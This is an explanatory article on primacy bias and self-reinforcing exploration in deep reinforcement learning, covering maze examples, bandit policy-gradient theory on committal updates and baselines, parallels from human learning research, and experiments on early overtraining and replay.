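# Primacy bias and self-reinforcing exploration in deep reinforcement learning

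## How does an agent's early behaviour shape what it learns later?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error instead of being shown the right answers. When the agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change and it receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm does this by changing the weights of a neural network.

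In reinforcement learning, unlike most other machine learning, the agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from. If luck early in training skews the behaviour, it also skews the data, and the skew may grow instead of fading. "Primacy bias" is the best-known name for this kind of problem, but people use the term loosely, and the mechanisms behind it vary considerably.

### A mouse in a maze

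A mouse in a grid maze can step up, down, left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 when it reaches a piece of cheese.

The mouse's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as 70% left and 30% right at a certain fork. A value function estimates how much reward lies ahead. It usually multiplies future reward by a factor γ for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.99, cheese 20 steps away counts for about 82% of its full value. Many algorithms learn these values by moving the estimate for one step slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, so early estimates feed into later ones.

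Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after each action *a* in situation *s* by an amount proportional to r · ∇θ log π(a|s), where r is the reward and π(a|s) is the action's probability under the policy. This makes the action more probable, in proportion to the reward. REINFORCE is on-policy, meaning that the agent learns only from data its current policy has just produced.

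Other agents store past interactions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Agents train more on old experience because it has been in the buffer longer. ICLR Blogposts' *It's Time to Move On* considers an agent that adds one observation to the buffer per step and trains on one drawn at random. After 100 steps, the agent has trained on its first observation 5.19 times on average, and on its fiftieth 0.71 times.

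Two runs of the same code can produce different results if they use different random seeds. The seed determines the random parts of a run, such as the initial weights, the mazes the mouse meets and the actions it samples.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach cheese in mazes where it was always in the top right corner. The cheese and the corner were therefore both reward correlates, features of the environment that coincide with reward during training. When the researchers moved the cheese to random places, the agents ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. The corner had become their proxy goal, a reward correlate that a trained agent pursues in place of the intended goal. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations that differ from training.

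Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal, because the features are simpler or the proxy yields reward more often along the way. On that view, the agent's habit of going to the corner depends mostly on the task and the network, and little on chance. The habit did appear across several random seeds. But when two correlates of reward are about equally easy to learn, the order of early events might affect which one the agent learns to pursue, by changing how it behaves.

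### The loop

In another version of the maze, a crumb worth 1 lies a few steps to the left of the start, and a wheel of cheese worth 10 lies at the end of a long corridor to the right. Reaching either one ends the attempt. A new mouse wanders at random and will very probably find the crumb first.

1. The policy picks actions. At the start it goes left about half the time.
2. The actions decide which data exist. Left turns often end at the crumb. Most right turns peter out before the wheel, so the record holds many crumbs and perhaps no wheel at all.
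3. The data update the policy. Left has earned reward and right has not, so the probability of going left rises, to 60% perhaps.
4. The new policy picks again, and the next batch of data contains fewer right turns than the last.

Each update is a sensible response to the data the agent has. When reinforcement learning succeeds, it relies on the same loop between behaviour and data. In an example from ICLR Blogposts, a chess program that moves at random will see plenty of openings but never learn to chase a king around an empty board, because only a better player reaches such positions.

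In supervised learning, a model's mistakes don't change the data it receives. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog still receives the next cat picture, with its label. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, calculated the difference from reinforcement learning exactly for a one-step game in which the learner sees a context, picks one action, and gets a reward of 1 if the action matches the context and 0 if it doesn't. If the policy picks the right action with probability p, an on-policy REINFORCE learner gets an update only a fraction p of the time, so its average update is p · ∇ log p. A supervised learner is given the right answer every time, so its update is ∇ log p. The extra factor p means that the policy learns slowly about actions it rarely takes. With two actions, the gradient with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p) for the reinforcement learner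 and 1 − p for the supervised learner. The reinforcement learner's gradient is therefore half as large at p = 0.5 and a hundredth as large at p = 0.01.

Schaul and colleagues then gave one network two contexts and a shared weight, so that progress in one tended to set back the other. About a fifth of the on-policy runs that began with low performance went through a stretch where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or below. Long stalls were more likely when the starting skill in the two contexts was more unequal. Supervised training of the same network removed the stalls, as did letting it learn from uniformly random actions. An unlucky initialisation could thus delay the on-policy learner for a long time. Permanent lock-in would need further conditions, because the only stable end point in this game is mastery of both contexts.

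### Three ways an early accident can last

Suppose the mouse still turns left after a million steps. The habit may have survived for any of three reasons.

The agent may have stopped trying the alternative. If it turns right once in ten thousand attempts and hardly ever reaches the wheel at the end of the corridor, it gets almost no experience that could change its preference. This is exploration lock-in, a failure of data. The network still works, and recordings of a few successful trips to the wheel would probably fix the problem.

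The network may also be unable to learn from useful data it already has. For example, the buffer may hold dozens of trips to the wheel, but heavy training on the first few hundred steps has fitted the network so closely to their quirks (overfitting) that later updates no longer help. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this failure primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a failing agent's stored experience was good enough to train a fresh copy of the same network, so they describe primacy bias as a failure to learn from data rather than to collect it.

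Features can compete even when no data is missing and the network is undamaged. In the maze where the cheese always lies in the corner, a mouse that learns to value the corner first will then reach the reward almost every time. In the formulas above, p is then close to 1, so the factor 1 − p is close to zero and almost no learning signal remains to attach value to the cheese. In a similar effect that psychologists call blocking, an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, saw something similar in maze agents that they trained on one coloured shape and then on another. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young liken this to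 gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others, and their model of the effect draws on Rescorla's work on associative learning.

Of the three, only exploration lock-in requires the behaviour-data loop. The factor 1 − p also appears in the supervised formula, so a classifier can neglect one cue because another already predicts the label. A network can also overfit an early batch of data, whoever collected it. The loop amplifies both of these problems. Nikishin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which an overfitted agent performs poorly, collects poor data, and is then even less likely to recover.

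The mechanisms are hard to tell apart from a learning curve alone, because each can flatten it in much the same way. Interventions are more informative. Data from another source should rescue an agent that has stopped exploring, while a fresh network trained on the old data should succeed where an overfitted one failed. If features are competing, it helps to show the agent cases in which they don't occur together. Langosco and colleagues did this in the platform game CoinRun, where the coin normally sits at the far end of the level. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much less likely to run past it. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another approach, the *tandem* experiment, in which two networks with different initial weights train on identical batches in identical order, but only one of them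 chooses the actions that generate the data. Any gap between the two therefore can't come from a difference in what they trained on.

### The human evidence

Deep learning researchers borrowed the idea of primacy from psychology, where the term already had more than one meaning. Mila's *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a plain-language companion to the paper by Nikishin and colleagues, describes an experiment by the social psychologist Solomon Asch. People who read that Steve was smart, diligent, critical, impulsive and jealous judged him more favourably than people who read the same adjectives in the opposite order. Asch's readers didn't choose what they read, and they had all the evidence, so a lack of data didn't cause the effect.

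The *hot stove effect* is the opposite case. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) argued that any learner that repeats what has succeeded will be biased against options that look worse at first than they really are. Someone whose first visit to a good lecture series falls on a dull evening may never go back, and so never finds out that the series is good. Someone who overrates a dull series keeps attending and so corrects the mistake. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but also makes the learner stick longer with options that really are bad. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proved that the bias remains even if the learner only samples the poor-looking option less often, rather than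 abandoning it.

It is less clear how strongly this affects real people. The web page *Hot Stove Effect* lists supporting evidence, including a finding that executives who had worked at financially distressed firms later borrowed and invested less, though they may simply have learned something true about risk. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports that the plain version of the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

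Nikishin and colleagues cite a precedent from research on operant learning, which is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein, 2013) reanalysed an experiment in which 200 students chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons. One button paid a fixed sum. The other paid either more or less than that, but about the same on average. The students saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. Those whose first press of the variable button paid badly chose it on 31% of later trials, compared with 47% for those whose first press of it paid well, and a gap remained at trial 100.

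Reduced sampling did not explain this by itself. Shteingart and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to each student, one that updates only the value of the chosen button and tends to avoid the button with the lower value. It gave 40% in both cases. The model matched the students (32% and 47%) only when the first outcome completely overwrote the button's starting value. Sampling also mattered. When the researchers simulated people who could see both payoffs, the gap shrank from 16 percentage points to 5, though they did not test this prediction in an experiment. The human precedent for primacy bias therefore seems to combine an outsized first impression with selective sampling that keeps it from being corrected, whereas Nikishin and colleagues use the term for a failure to learn.

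Later experiments suggest that the effect fades when people keep getting fresh evidence. Kóbor and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience on risky decisions*, found that caution after early losses weakened as new experience accumulated, and that a long bad start had no more lasting effect than a short one. Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, made participants try every option regularly. In two experiments with 382 people, the early odds of winning had no lasting effect on choices. In a third, with 390, the early range of payoffs had a modest lasting effect, mainly on choices between low-paying options. Forced sampling may be why the early odds didn't matter later, though the design also differed from the button experiment in other ways.

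Rich and Gureckis show how missing data and competition between features can combine to trap a learner in a wrong rule. They asked 101 people to harvest honey from cartoon bees with four visible features, where only one combination of two features marked a bee as dangerous. Some participants learned whether a bee was dangerous only if they tried to harvest from it, while the rest found out either way. In a later test, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely, which led them to consistently pass up some harmless bees. In computer simulations of a similar task, the trap disappeared when the model could not narrow its attention to a few features. It also disappeared when the model received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected trials instead of trials it had chosen.

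## Can luck alone fix an agent on the worse of two options?

Luck alone can fix an agent on the worse option under some learning rules, and the chance need not be small. Under others, the agent recovers with probability 1, though this may take longer than any realistic training run. Theorists have worked this out mainly for bandits, which are problems with one situation and several actions. The name comes from slot machines, so researchers call the actions arms. Each pull gives a reward, and the agent has to find the arm with the highest average reward. A bandit has no distant states to reach and, in its simplest form, no neural network to overfit, so it isolates the feedback loop between the agent's behaviour and its data.

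### The learning rules

A softmax policy keeps a score θ(a) for each arm a and converts the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ exp θ(a′), where the sum runs over all the arms.

With two arms, the agent's choice depends only on the difference between their scores. If θ is the better arm's score minus the worse arm's, the agent pulls the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 it pulls each arm half the time, and at θ = −2 it pulls the better arm 12% of the time.

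The policy gradient is the change in the scores that raises the expected reward fastest. The agent can't calculate it without knowing the arms' expected rewards, so it estimates the gradient from its latest pull. This estimate is the stochastic policy gradient, and following it is the REINFORCE rule from the maze. After pulling arm a and receiving reward r, the agent adds α(1 − π(a))r to that arm's score and subtracts απ(a′)r from the score of every other arm a′. Here α is the step size, or learning rate.

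The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the scores. For a softmax bandit, the agent adds αr/π(a) to the score of the arm it pulled and leaves the other scores unchanged. Dividing by π(a) makes the update very large when the arm was an unlikely choice. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers often interpret TRPO and PPO, two popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms, as versions of this rule.

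Either rule can include a baseline, a number b that the agent subtracts from the reward r. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and so the baseline's contributions cancel on average. The baseline's usual purpose is to reduce the variance of the updates.

### Committal updates

Chung, Thomas and colleagues showed in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) that the baseline can also determine whether the agent gets stuck. If b is lower than every reward, r − b is always positive, so each pull makes the same arm more likely next time, even if it is the worst one (a committal update). A baseline higher than every reward makes an arm less likely after each pull, which can slow learning but also makes it harder for the agent to settle on a bad arm.

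Suppose the right arm always pays 1 and the wrong arm always pays 0. The agent uses the natural gradient with b = −1 and α = 1. A wrong pull gives r − b = 1, so the wrong arm's score rises by 1 divided by its own probability, 1 − p. Since 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^θ, each wrong pull lowers θ by 1 + e^θ. Starting from even odds, a run of wrong pulls goes like this:

1. The wrong arm's probability is 0.5. Pulling it lowers θ by 2, from 0 to −2.
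2. The probability is now 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.881. Another wrong pull lowers θ by 1.135, to −3.135.
3. The probability is 0.958. The next wrong pull lowers θ by 1.043, to −4.179.
4. The probability is 0.985, and after that 0.994, 0.998 and so on.

The chance of pulling the wrong arm every time is the product of these numbers:

0.5 × 0.881 × 0.958 × 0.985 × 0.994 × 0.998 × … ≈ 0.412

The product doesn't shrink to zero because the right arm's probability falls by a factor of nearly three with each pull, so even endless further pulls add little chance of trying it. About 41% of runs will therefore never try the right arm. The share that ends up on the wrong arm is slightly higher, since a run can also switch to it after pulling the right one. With a step size of 0.5, the share that never tries the right arm is 24%.

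The average update is correct whatever θ is. A right pull raises θ by 2/p and happens with probability p, while a wrong pull lowers it by 1/(1 − p) and happens with probability 1 − p, so the average change is 2 − 1 = +1 per pull. But jumps that hardly any run ever makes keep this average up. After nine wrong pulls in a row, the right arm's probability is about 0.00004, and a right pull would raise θ by about 54,000.

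Chung and colleagues proved that the chance of pulling the wrong arm forever is above zero for every fixed negative baseline and every fixed step size. They also simulated 100 runs of 200 pulls at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. The agent ended on the wrong arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. A baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem in this bandit, because pulling either arm then makes the right arm more likely.

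To show that variance wasn't the cause, they tested three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy gave about 88% of pulls to the worst arm and 0.6% to the best. They calculated the baseline that minimizes variance, then raised and lowered it by 0.5. Either change increases the variance by the same amount. With the raised baseline, all 15 runs in their plot reached the best arm. Some runs settled on the arm paying 0.7 with the lowered baseline, and some did with the minimum-variance baseline.

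They then proved that in this bandit the minimum-variance baseline can fail, while a baseline with higher variance succeeds with probability 1. The minimum-variance baseline can drop below 0.7, and then pulling the second-best arm makes the agent more likely to pull it again. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 never has this effect, but to choose one the designer must already know roughly the rewards of the two best arms. The starting policy also mattered. When all three arms began with equal probability, the minimum-variance baseline did very well, though the lowered baseline still failed in some runs.

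The results carried over only partly to problems with several steps. In a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 0.8 nearby and 1 farther away, agents with low baselines settled on a behaviour sooner, and sometimes on a worse one. In a larger grid with four rooms, natural-gradient agents with low baselines also tended to get stuck. Changing the baseline made little difference to plain-gradient agents in that grid, and in one version those with the higher baseline earned less reward.

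### How fast is too fast?

Mei and colleagues defined a committal rate to measure how committal an update is. If the agent happens to pull the same arm a at every step, the rate describes how quickly the probability of choosing any other arm, 1 − π(a), shrinks with the number of pulls t. If this probability shrinks like 1/t^κ, the committal rate is κ. Formally, κ is the supremum of the exponents α for which t^α(1 − π(a)) stays bounded. An exponential decline gives an infinite rate, and a policy that never approaches certainty has a rate of zero.

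The threshold is a committal rate of κ = 1. If the chance of trying something else falls like 1/t, the agent will eventually try something else, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the chance falls like 1/t², the sum is finite and the agent may never try anything else. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can be certain of reaching the best arm only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse arm. The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, while the plain softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1.

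The plain gradient behaves differently on the same two-armed problem, again with b = −1 and α = 1. A wrong pull now lowers θ by 2p, which shrinks as the agent becomes more confident.

| Pull | Natural gradient: chance of a wrong pull | Natural gradient: chance that all pulls so far were wrong | Plain gradient: chance of a wrong pull | Plain gradient: chance that all pulls so far were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
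| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.731 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.422 | 0.823 | 0.301 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.416 | 0.869 | 0.261 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.413 | 0.896 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 0.99996 | 0.412 | 0.949 | 0.166 |

(Each "chance of a wrong pull" assumes that all earlier pulls were wrong.)

With the natural gradient, the chance of an unbroken run of wrong pulls levels off at 41.2%. With the plain gradient, it keeps falling slowly towards zero, reaching about 5% after 100 pulls and 0.5% after 10,000.

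If the agent knew the exact gradient, the natural version's shortfall from the best possible reward would shrink exponentially, compared with 1/t for the plain version. But Mei and colleagues proved that when an agent learns from its own samples, an algorithm generally can't both reach the best arm with probability 1 and have some chance of converging faster than 1/t. To converge that fast, the agent must commit quickly to the best arm when that arm keeps coming up. If it can't tell which arm is best, it will commit just as quickly to a bad arm that keeps coming up by luck. The proof assumes that rewards are free of noise and that the algorithm has the same committal rate for the best arm and at least one other.

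A low committal rate is not enough by itself, since an agent that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing. A fast algorithm may still be a reasonable choice, and Mei and colleagues suggest running several copies and keeping the best. If each run had a 41% chance of failing, five independent runs would all fail about 1% of the time.

They also use the trade-off to explain why success in deep reinforcement learning depends so much on the random seed. They argue that having to try several seeds is unavoidable because TRPO and PPO build on the natural gradient. This probably claims too much. PPO normally subtracts an estimate of the expected reward as a baseline, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's true expected reward. When the agent pulls one arm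 almost every time, its expected reward is close to that arm's reward, so the reward minus the baseline is close to zero. This brings the committal rate down to 1. The variance of the updates is still unbounded, so lower variance can't explain why the baseline helps.

However, real agents have to learn their baseline. If the estimate starts near zero and all rewards are positive, the baseline will be low for a while. Early updates will then be committal, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

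### Plain policy gradient escapes in the end

The plain softmax gradient has a much stronger guarantee. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved it only for very small step sizes, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant step size. In a four-armed test problem, the earlier proof would have limited the step size to about 0.00007, while the new experiments used step sizes from 1 to 1,000.

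The core of the proof is an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose that from some point on the agent pulls only one arm. It then pulls every other arm only finitely often, so the other arms' probabilities must add up to a finite total over time.
2. The favoured arm's score rises in steps proportional to 1 − π(a), which is the combined probability of the other arms. Those steps therefore also add up to something finite, and the score stays bounded.
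3. The other arms' scores stay bounded for similar reasons. If all the scores are bounded, every arm's probability stays above some fixed positive number.
4. But an agent pulls such an arm infinitely often, which contradicts the starting assumption.

So the agent always keeps trying at least two arms. It also can't keep trying only inferior ones. If it did, the worst of them would earn less than the policy's average, which would keep that arm's score down, while the best arm's score would stay bounded from below. The best arm would then remain likely enough to be pulled again. Once the agent keeps pulling the best arm, the steady effect of the average gradient eventually outweighs the noise.

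The theorem assumes that no two arms have the same average reward. Ties cause a different problem, in which the agent drifts between equally good options. This is similar to a Pólya urn, where drawing a colour makes that colour more common.

### Recovery can take too long

An agent that is certain to find the best option eventually may still take a very long time. In the experiments in *Small steps no more*, all ten runs at step sizes of 1 and 10 converged quickly. After a million pulls, however, one of the ten runs at a step size of 100 was still far from the best reward, as were three of the ten at 1,000. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* describes a harder test, with 20 arms, very noisy rewards, and a starting policy that gave 88% of pulls to an arm whose reward averaged 0.95, when the best arm averaged 0.97. The agent, which used the natural gradient with a value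 baseline, needed about 8 million updates to escape.

When the agent is nearly certain of an arm, the plain gradient makes only small updates. This keeps the agent from committing to that arm any faster, but it also makes the agent slow to switch. With two arms and a single score for the better one, each pull raises that score on average by α · p(1 − p) times the gap between the arms' average rewards, where α is the step size and p is the probability of choosing the better arm. Schaul and colleagues found the same factor p(1 − p) in their one-step game. With p = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, the average rise is about 0.00001 per pull.

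In *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) measured regret, the total reward an agent loses by not always pulling the best arm. With two arms and a step size somewhat below the gap between their average rewards, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of pulls. With a step size above the gap, regret is much higher on some bandits. For a gap of 0.1 and a step size of 0.2, their formula implies that regret grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of pulls.

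In their example, the better arm gives a reward of +1 or −1 at random, with a slightly positive average, and the worse arm always gives 0. If the better arm happens to give −1 several times early on, its score drops and the agent tries it less often. Pulling the worse arm gives a reward of 0, which changes no scores. Once the probability of choosing the better arm falls below 1/(2T) in a run of T pulls, the agent will probably never try it again in that run. This is the hot stove effect in a policy gradient agent. In simulations, Baudry and colleagues found that most runs either converged on the better arm or kept neglecting it to the end.

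More arms can make the problem worse. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a bandit with two good arms that pay almost the same and many bad ones. While the agent is learning to avoid the bad arms, it can hardly tell the two good ones apart, yet their scores don't rise together. Unless the step size is tiny, on the order of the squared gap between the good arms' payoffs, the policy comes to favor one of them at random. By the time the agent has learned to avoid the bad arms, one good arm has nearly all the probability, and it may be the slightly worse one.

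Lattimore's analysis uses a continuous-time approximation. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) extends the positive half of the result, a limit on regret when the step size is small enough, to ordinary separate pulls. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) relaxes the conditions on the step size. But choosing a safe step size is still difficult because a designer rarely knows the gap between the options' average rewards in advance. When two options give nearly the same reward, the loss per pull is small, though the options may differ in other ways that matter, as the cheese and the corner did.

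### When arms share features

So far each arm has had its own score. In a neural network the actions share weights, so updating one action's score also changes the others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) took a first step towards this case. It described each arm by a short list of fixed features and scored it by a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every arm.

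The guarantee still holds under certain conditions, again at any constant step size. Roughly, the features have to fit the order of the rewards, so that moving the weights towards better arms doesn't also favour worse ones. Giving each arm its own score meets the conditions automatically.

Without such conditions, the agent can get stuck permanently. Lin and colleagues compared two four-armed bandits, each with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and two features per arm. The bandits differed only in that the features of the second and third arms were swapped. Both agents started from the same weights and received the exact gradient, so luck in the pulls played no part. The first agent reached the arm with reward 9. The second stopped at the arm with reward 8, because any small change to its weights from there would have lowered its expected reward. In this case, a bad starting point was enough to trap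 the agent, and a different one would have avoided it.

Lin and colleagues leave to future work both problems with many situations and nonlinear function approximation, which includes deep networks. A deep network learns its features during training, so early experience could also affect whether conditions like theirs hold later. We therefore can't conclude from these theorems whether a deep agent will eventually escape an early preference.

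### Why sampling every action breaks the loop

In the worked example, the agent's own policy determines how often it gets a chance to correct itself. Chung and colleagues proved that, for bandits, choosing arms with a separate policy solves the problem. This second policy gives every arm at least a minimum probability, and the agent uses the results to train the first. To keep the average update correct, the agent uses importance sampling, dividing by the probability that the second policy gave the chosen arm.

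Suppose the agent must pull each arm with a probability of at least 5%. It will then pull the right arm at least once in 20 pulls on average, however low the first policy's score for that arm has fallen. The chance of 100 wrong pulls in a row is at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A right pull now raises θ by at most 2/0.05 = 40, whereas before it could raise θ by 54,000. The average change is still +1 per pull, but it no longer depends on very rare jumps. Over many pulls, the steady rise outweighs the random variation, so individual runs follow the average.

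The minimum probability can fall below 5% over time. Chung and colleagues' proof works for any bounded baseline as long as the minimum shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. In the worked example, the right arm's probability shrinks exponentially, which is much too fast for the proof to apply.

Forced exploration makes the agent keep pulling arms it already has good reason to avoid. Mei and colleagues also note that giving every action a minimum probability is impractical when there are very many actions. A common alternative is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy's choices varied. Chung and colleagues note that this bonus may keep the agent from committing to a bad arm, but can also keep it from settling completely on the best one.

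Long sequences of actions are even harder to discover, because an agent can try every action often enough and still not try every route. If the wheel of cheese lies ten steps to the right, and the mouse steps right only 5% of the time, it will take all ten steps in a row about once in ten trillion attempts.

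## What did the experiments that named the primacy bias show?

The bandit agents in the last section failed because they stopped pulling the better arm. Nikishin and colleagues studied agents that failed even though they had already collected useful experience. They defined the primacy bias as overfitting to early experience in a way that harms all later learning. In their view, the bias has several causes and effects, connected by poor learning from early data.

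### Heavy priming

The two main demonstrations used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm with two kinds of network. The critic estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the actor, which is the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates. SAC also adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. By default, it makes one update per environment step, using samples from its replay buffer.

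In the heavy-priming test, an agent had to learn to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The task, quadruped-run, comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. Nikishin and colleagues let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent had still not recovered. They ran the test ten times. They also tried eleven strengths of L2 regularization, a common remedy for overfitting that penalizes large weights, but the agent did not recover with any of them.

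The primed agent's early training was extreme. It made 1,000 updates per data point, while a standard agent makes one. Even an agent with a replay ratio of 9 would have made only about 900 updates by its hundredth step. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would train an agent this way in practice. The test shows that early overtraining can ruin an agent, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

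Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the test with milder priming on a simpler task, finger-spin. They collected 1,000 random steps and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them (25 to 100 per data point). Many of the primed agents started learning later, with a longer delay after more priming, and some got stuck. The damage in the original test may therefore have been permanent only because the priming was so heavy or the task so hard.

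Hussing and colleagues also doubt that overfitting is the explanation. An overfitted network predicts its training data well and new data badly. The primed critics made bad predictions even for the steps they had trained on, because their estimates of future reward had grown to extreme sizes. The estimates also blew up without any priming when SAC made 32 updates per step on another task, humanoid-run, and this happened at various points in training, not only near the start. So it is uncertain whether the problem is overfitting, and whether it has much to do with the earliest data. There is much stronger evidence that heavy training on little data can harm later learning.

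### A fresh network with a failed agent's data

A primed agent behaves badly and so collects bad data, and either could explain why it doesn't recover. To separate the two, Nikishin and colleagues trained a SAC agent on quadruped-run with 9 updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then restarted the agent from scratch with the failed agent's data as its initial replay buffer. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. This result also comes from ten runs.

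Nikishin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task with sparse rewards, where a cart has to swing a pole upright and gets no reward for partial progress. In one run, DrQ, an agent that learns from camera images, earned almost nothing and made no progress, although its replay buffer showed that it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. The critic had probably collapsed. A critic learns largely from its own estimates for later steps, so if it predicts no reward anywhere, those predictions reinforce one another, and a few real rewards may be too little to correct them. The problem went away when the researchers periodically reset part of the network and kept the buffer. They say they saw such runs often. In a shorter version of the paper, they conclude that the bias is more a problem of optimization than of exploration.

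This result fits awkwardly with the vicious circle the paper also describes, in which a bad agent collects bad data. The failed agent's data may well have been worse than a healthy agent's, but a new network could learn from it, so poor data was not the main obstacle in this test. The circle can still make a primacy bias worse.

If exploration lock-in had been the problem, inheriting the data should have helped much less. A new mouse will soon turn left too if it learns from a buffer that holds a thousand trips to the crumb and none to the wheel. The two problems can still make each other worse. An agent that can't improve keeps visiting the same poor situations, so it collects a narrow range of data. Training repeatedly on such data, as an agent does once it stops exploring, probably makes overfitting more likely.

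The swap doesn't completely separate data from learning, because the new agent also kept collecting its own experience. The tandem experiments in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggest that this experience matters a great deal. On 57 Atari games, the passive network generally failed to learn well from data that was good enough for the active one. It tended to misjudge actions that were rare in the data, and it couldn't correct those errors by trying the actions itself. When 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own actions, the gap between the two networks shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

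A new network trained only on the failed agent's buffer might therefore have failed too. The swap shows that the old data was enough for an agent that could also collect new data by trying its own actions. The failed agent could do this too and still failed, so the state of its networks must have made a difference. Part of that difference could still be exploration, since a new network also starts out behaving differently. Giving the failed network a successful agent's data would help to settle this.

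The choice of algorithm may also matter, because SAC's bonus for varied actions could be one reason a failing agent's buffer held such useful data. An agent without the bonus might stop exploring much sooner and leave little useful data for a new network.

*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) used a wider range of tasks to compare the best experience an agent has collected with the average performance of its learned policy. A large gap means the agent has found good behaviour but not learned it. If the gap is small and performance is still poor, the agent hasn't explored enough. The mouse that only knows the crumb would have no gap, because its best experience and its usual behaviour are both worth 1.

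Berseth tested two popular algorithms, DQN and PPO, and found that the best experience was typically two to three times better than the learned policy. In many environments this gap was larger than the agent's total improvement since the start of training. Adding exploration bonuses or using larger networks widened it. This supports the view that failure to learn from good data is common. However, the best of many attempts will always look better than the average, partly through luck, so even an agent that learns well would show some gap. The measure also includes any failure to learn from good experience, whether or not early data caused it.

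All of these experiments judged agents by return, the total reward they earn. A four-legged robot that never learns to run has a low return, but it isn't competently pursuing some other goal. In the maze where the cheese always lies in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner earns as much as one that seeks the cheese. A researcher would have to move the cheese to find out whether early overtraining affects which of these a mouse learns to seek, and none of these experiments included a test like that.

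### Why replay might make it worse

Nikishin and colleagues suspected three common design choices: replay buffers, high replay ratios and long n-step targets.

An agent draws the oldest experience in its replay buffer most often, as the earlier 100-step example showed. Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, worked out the general pattern. Let β be the number of samples the agent draws per step, which is the replay ratio times the batch size. If the agent draws evenly from a buffer that grows by one data point per step, then after N steps it will on average have drawn data point t about this many times:

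β · (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ β · ln(N/t)

(The logarithm is a poor approximation for the first few data points, but the sum is exact.)

Kang and colleagues used a replay ratio of 10 and batches of 256 in their experiments, so β = 2,560. If training starts at the first step and runs for a million steps, the agent will draw its first data point about 36,800 times and its 500,000th about 1,770 times. More than half of the draws of the first data point happen in the first 1,000 steps. Later in training, old data points get no more weight than new ones in any single batch. The danger is therefore mostly early on, when the agent trains very heavily on a tiny dataset.

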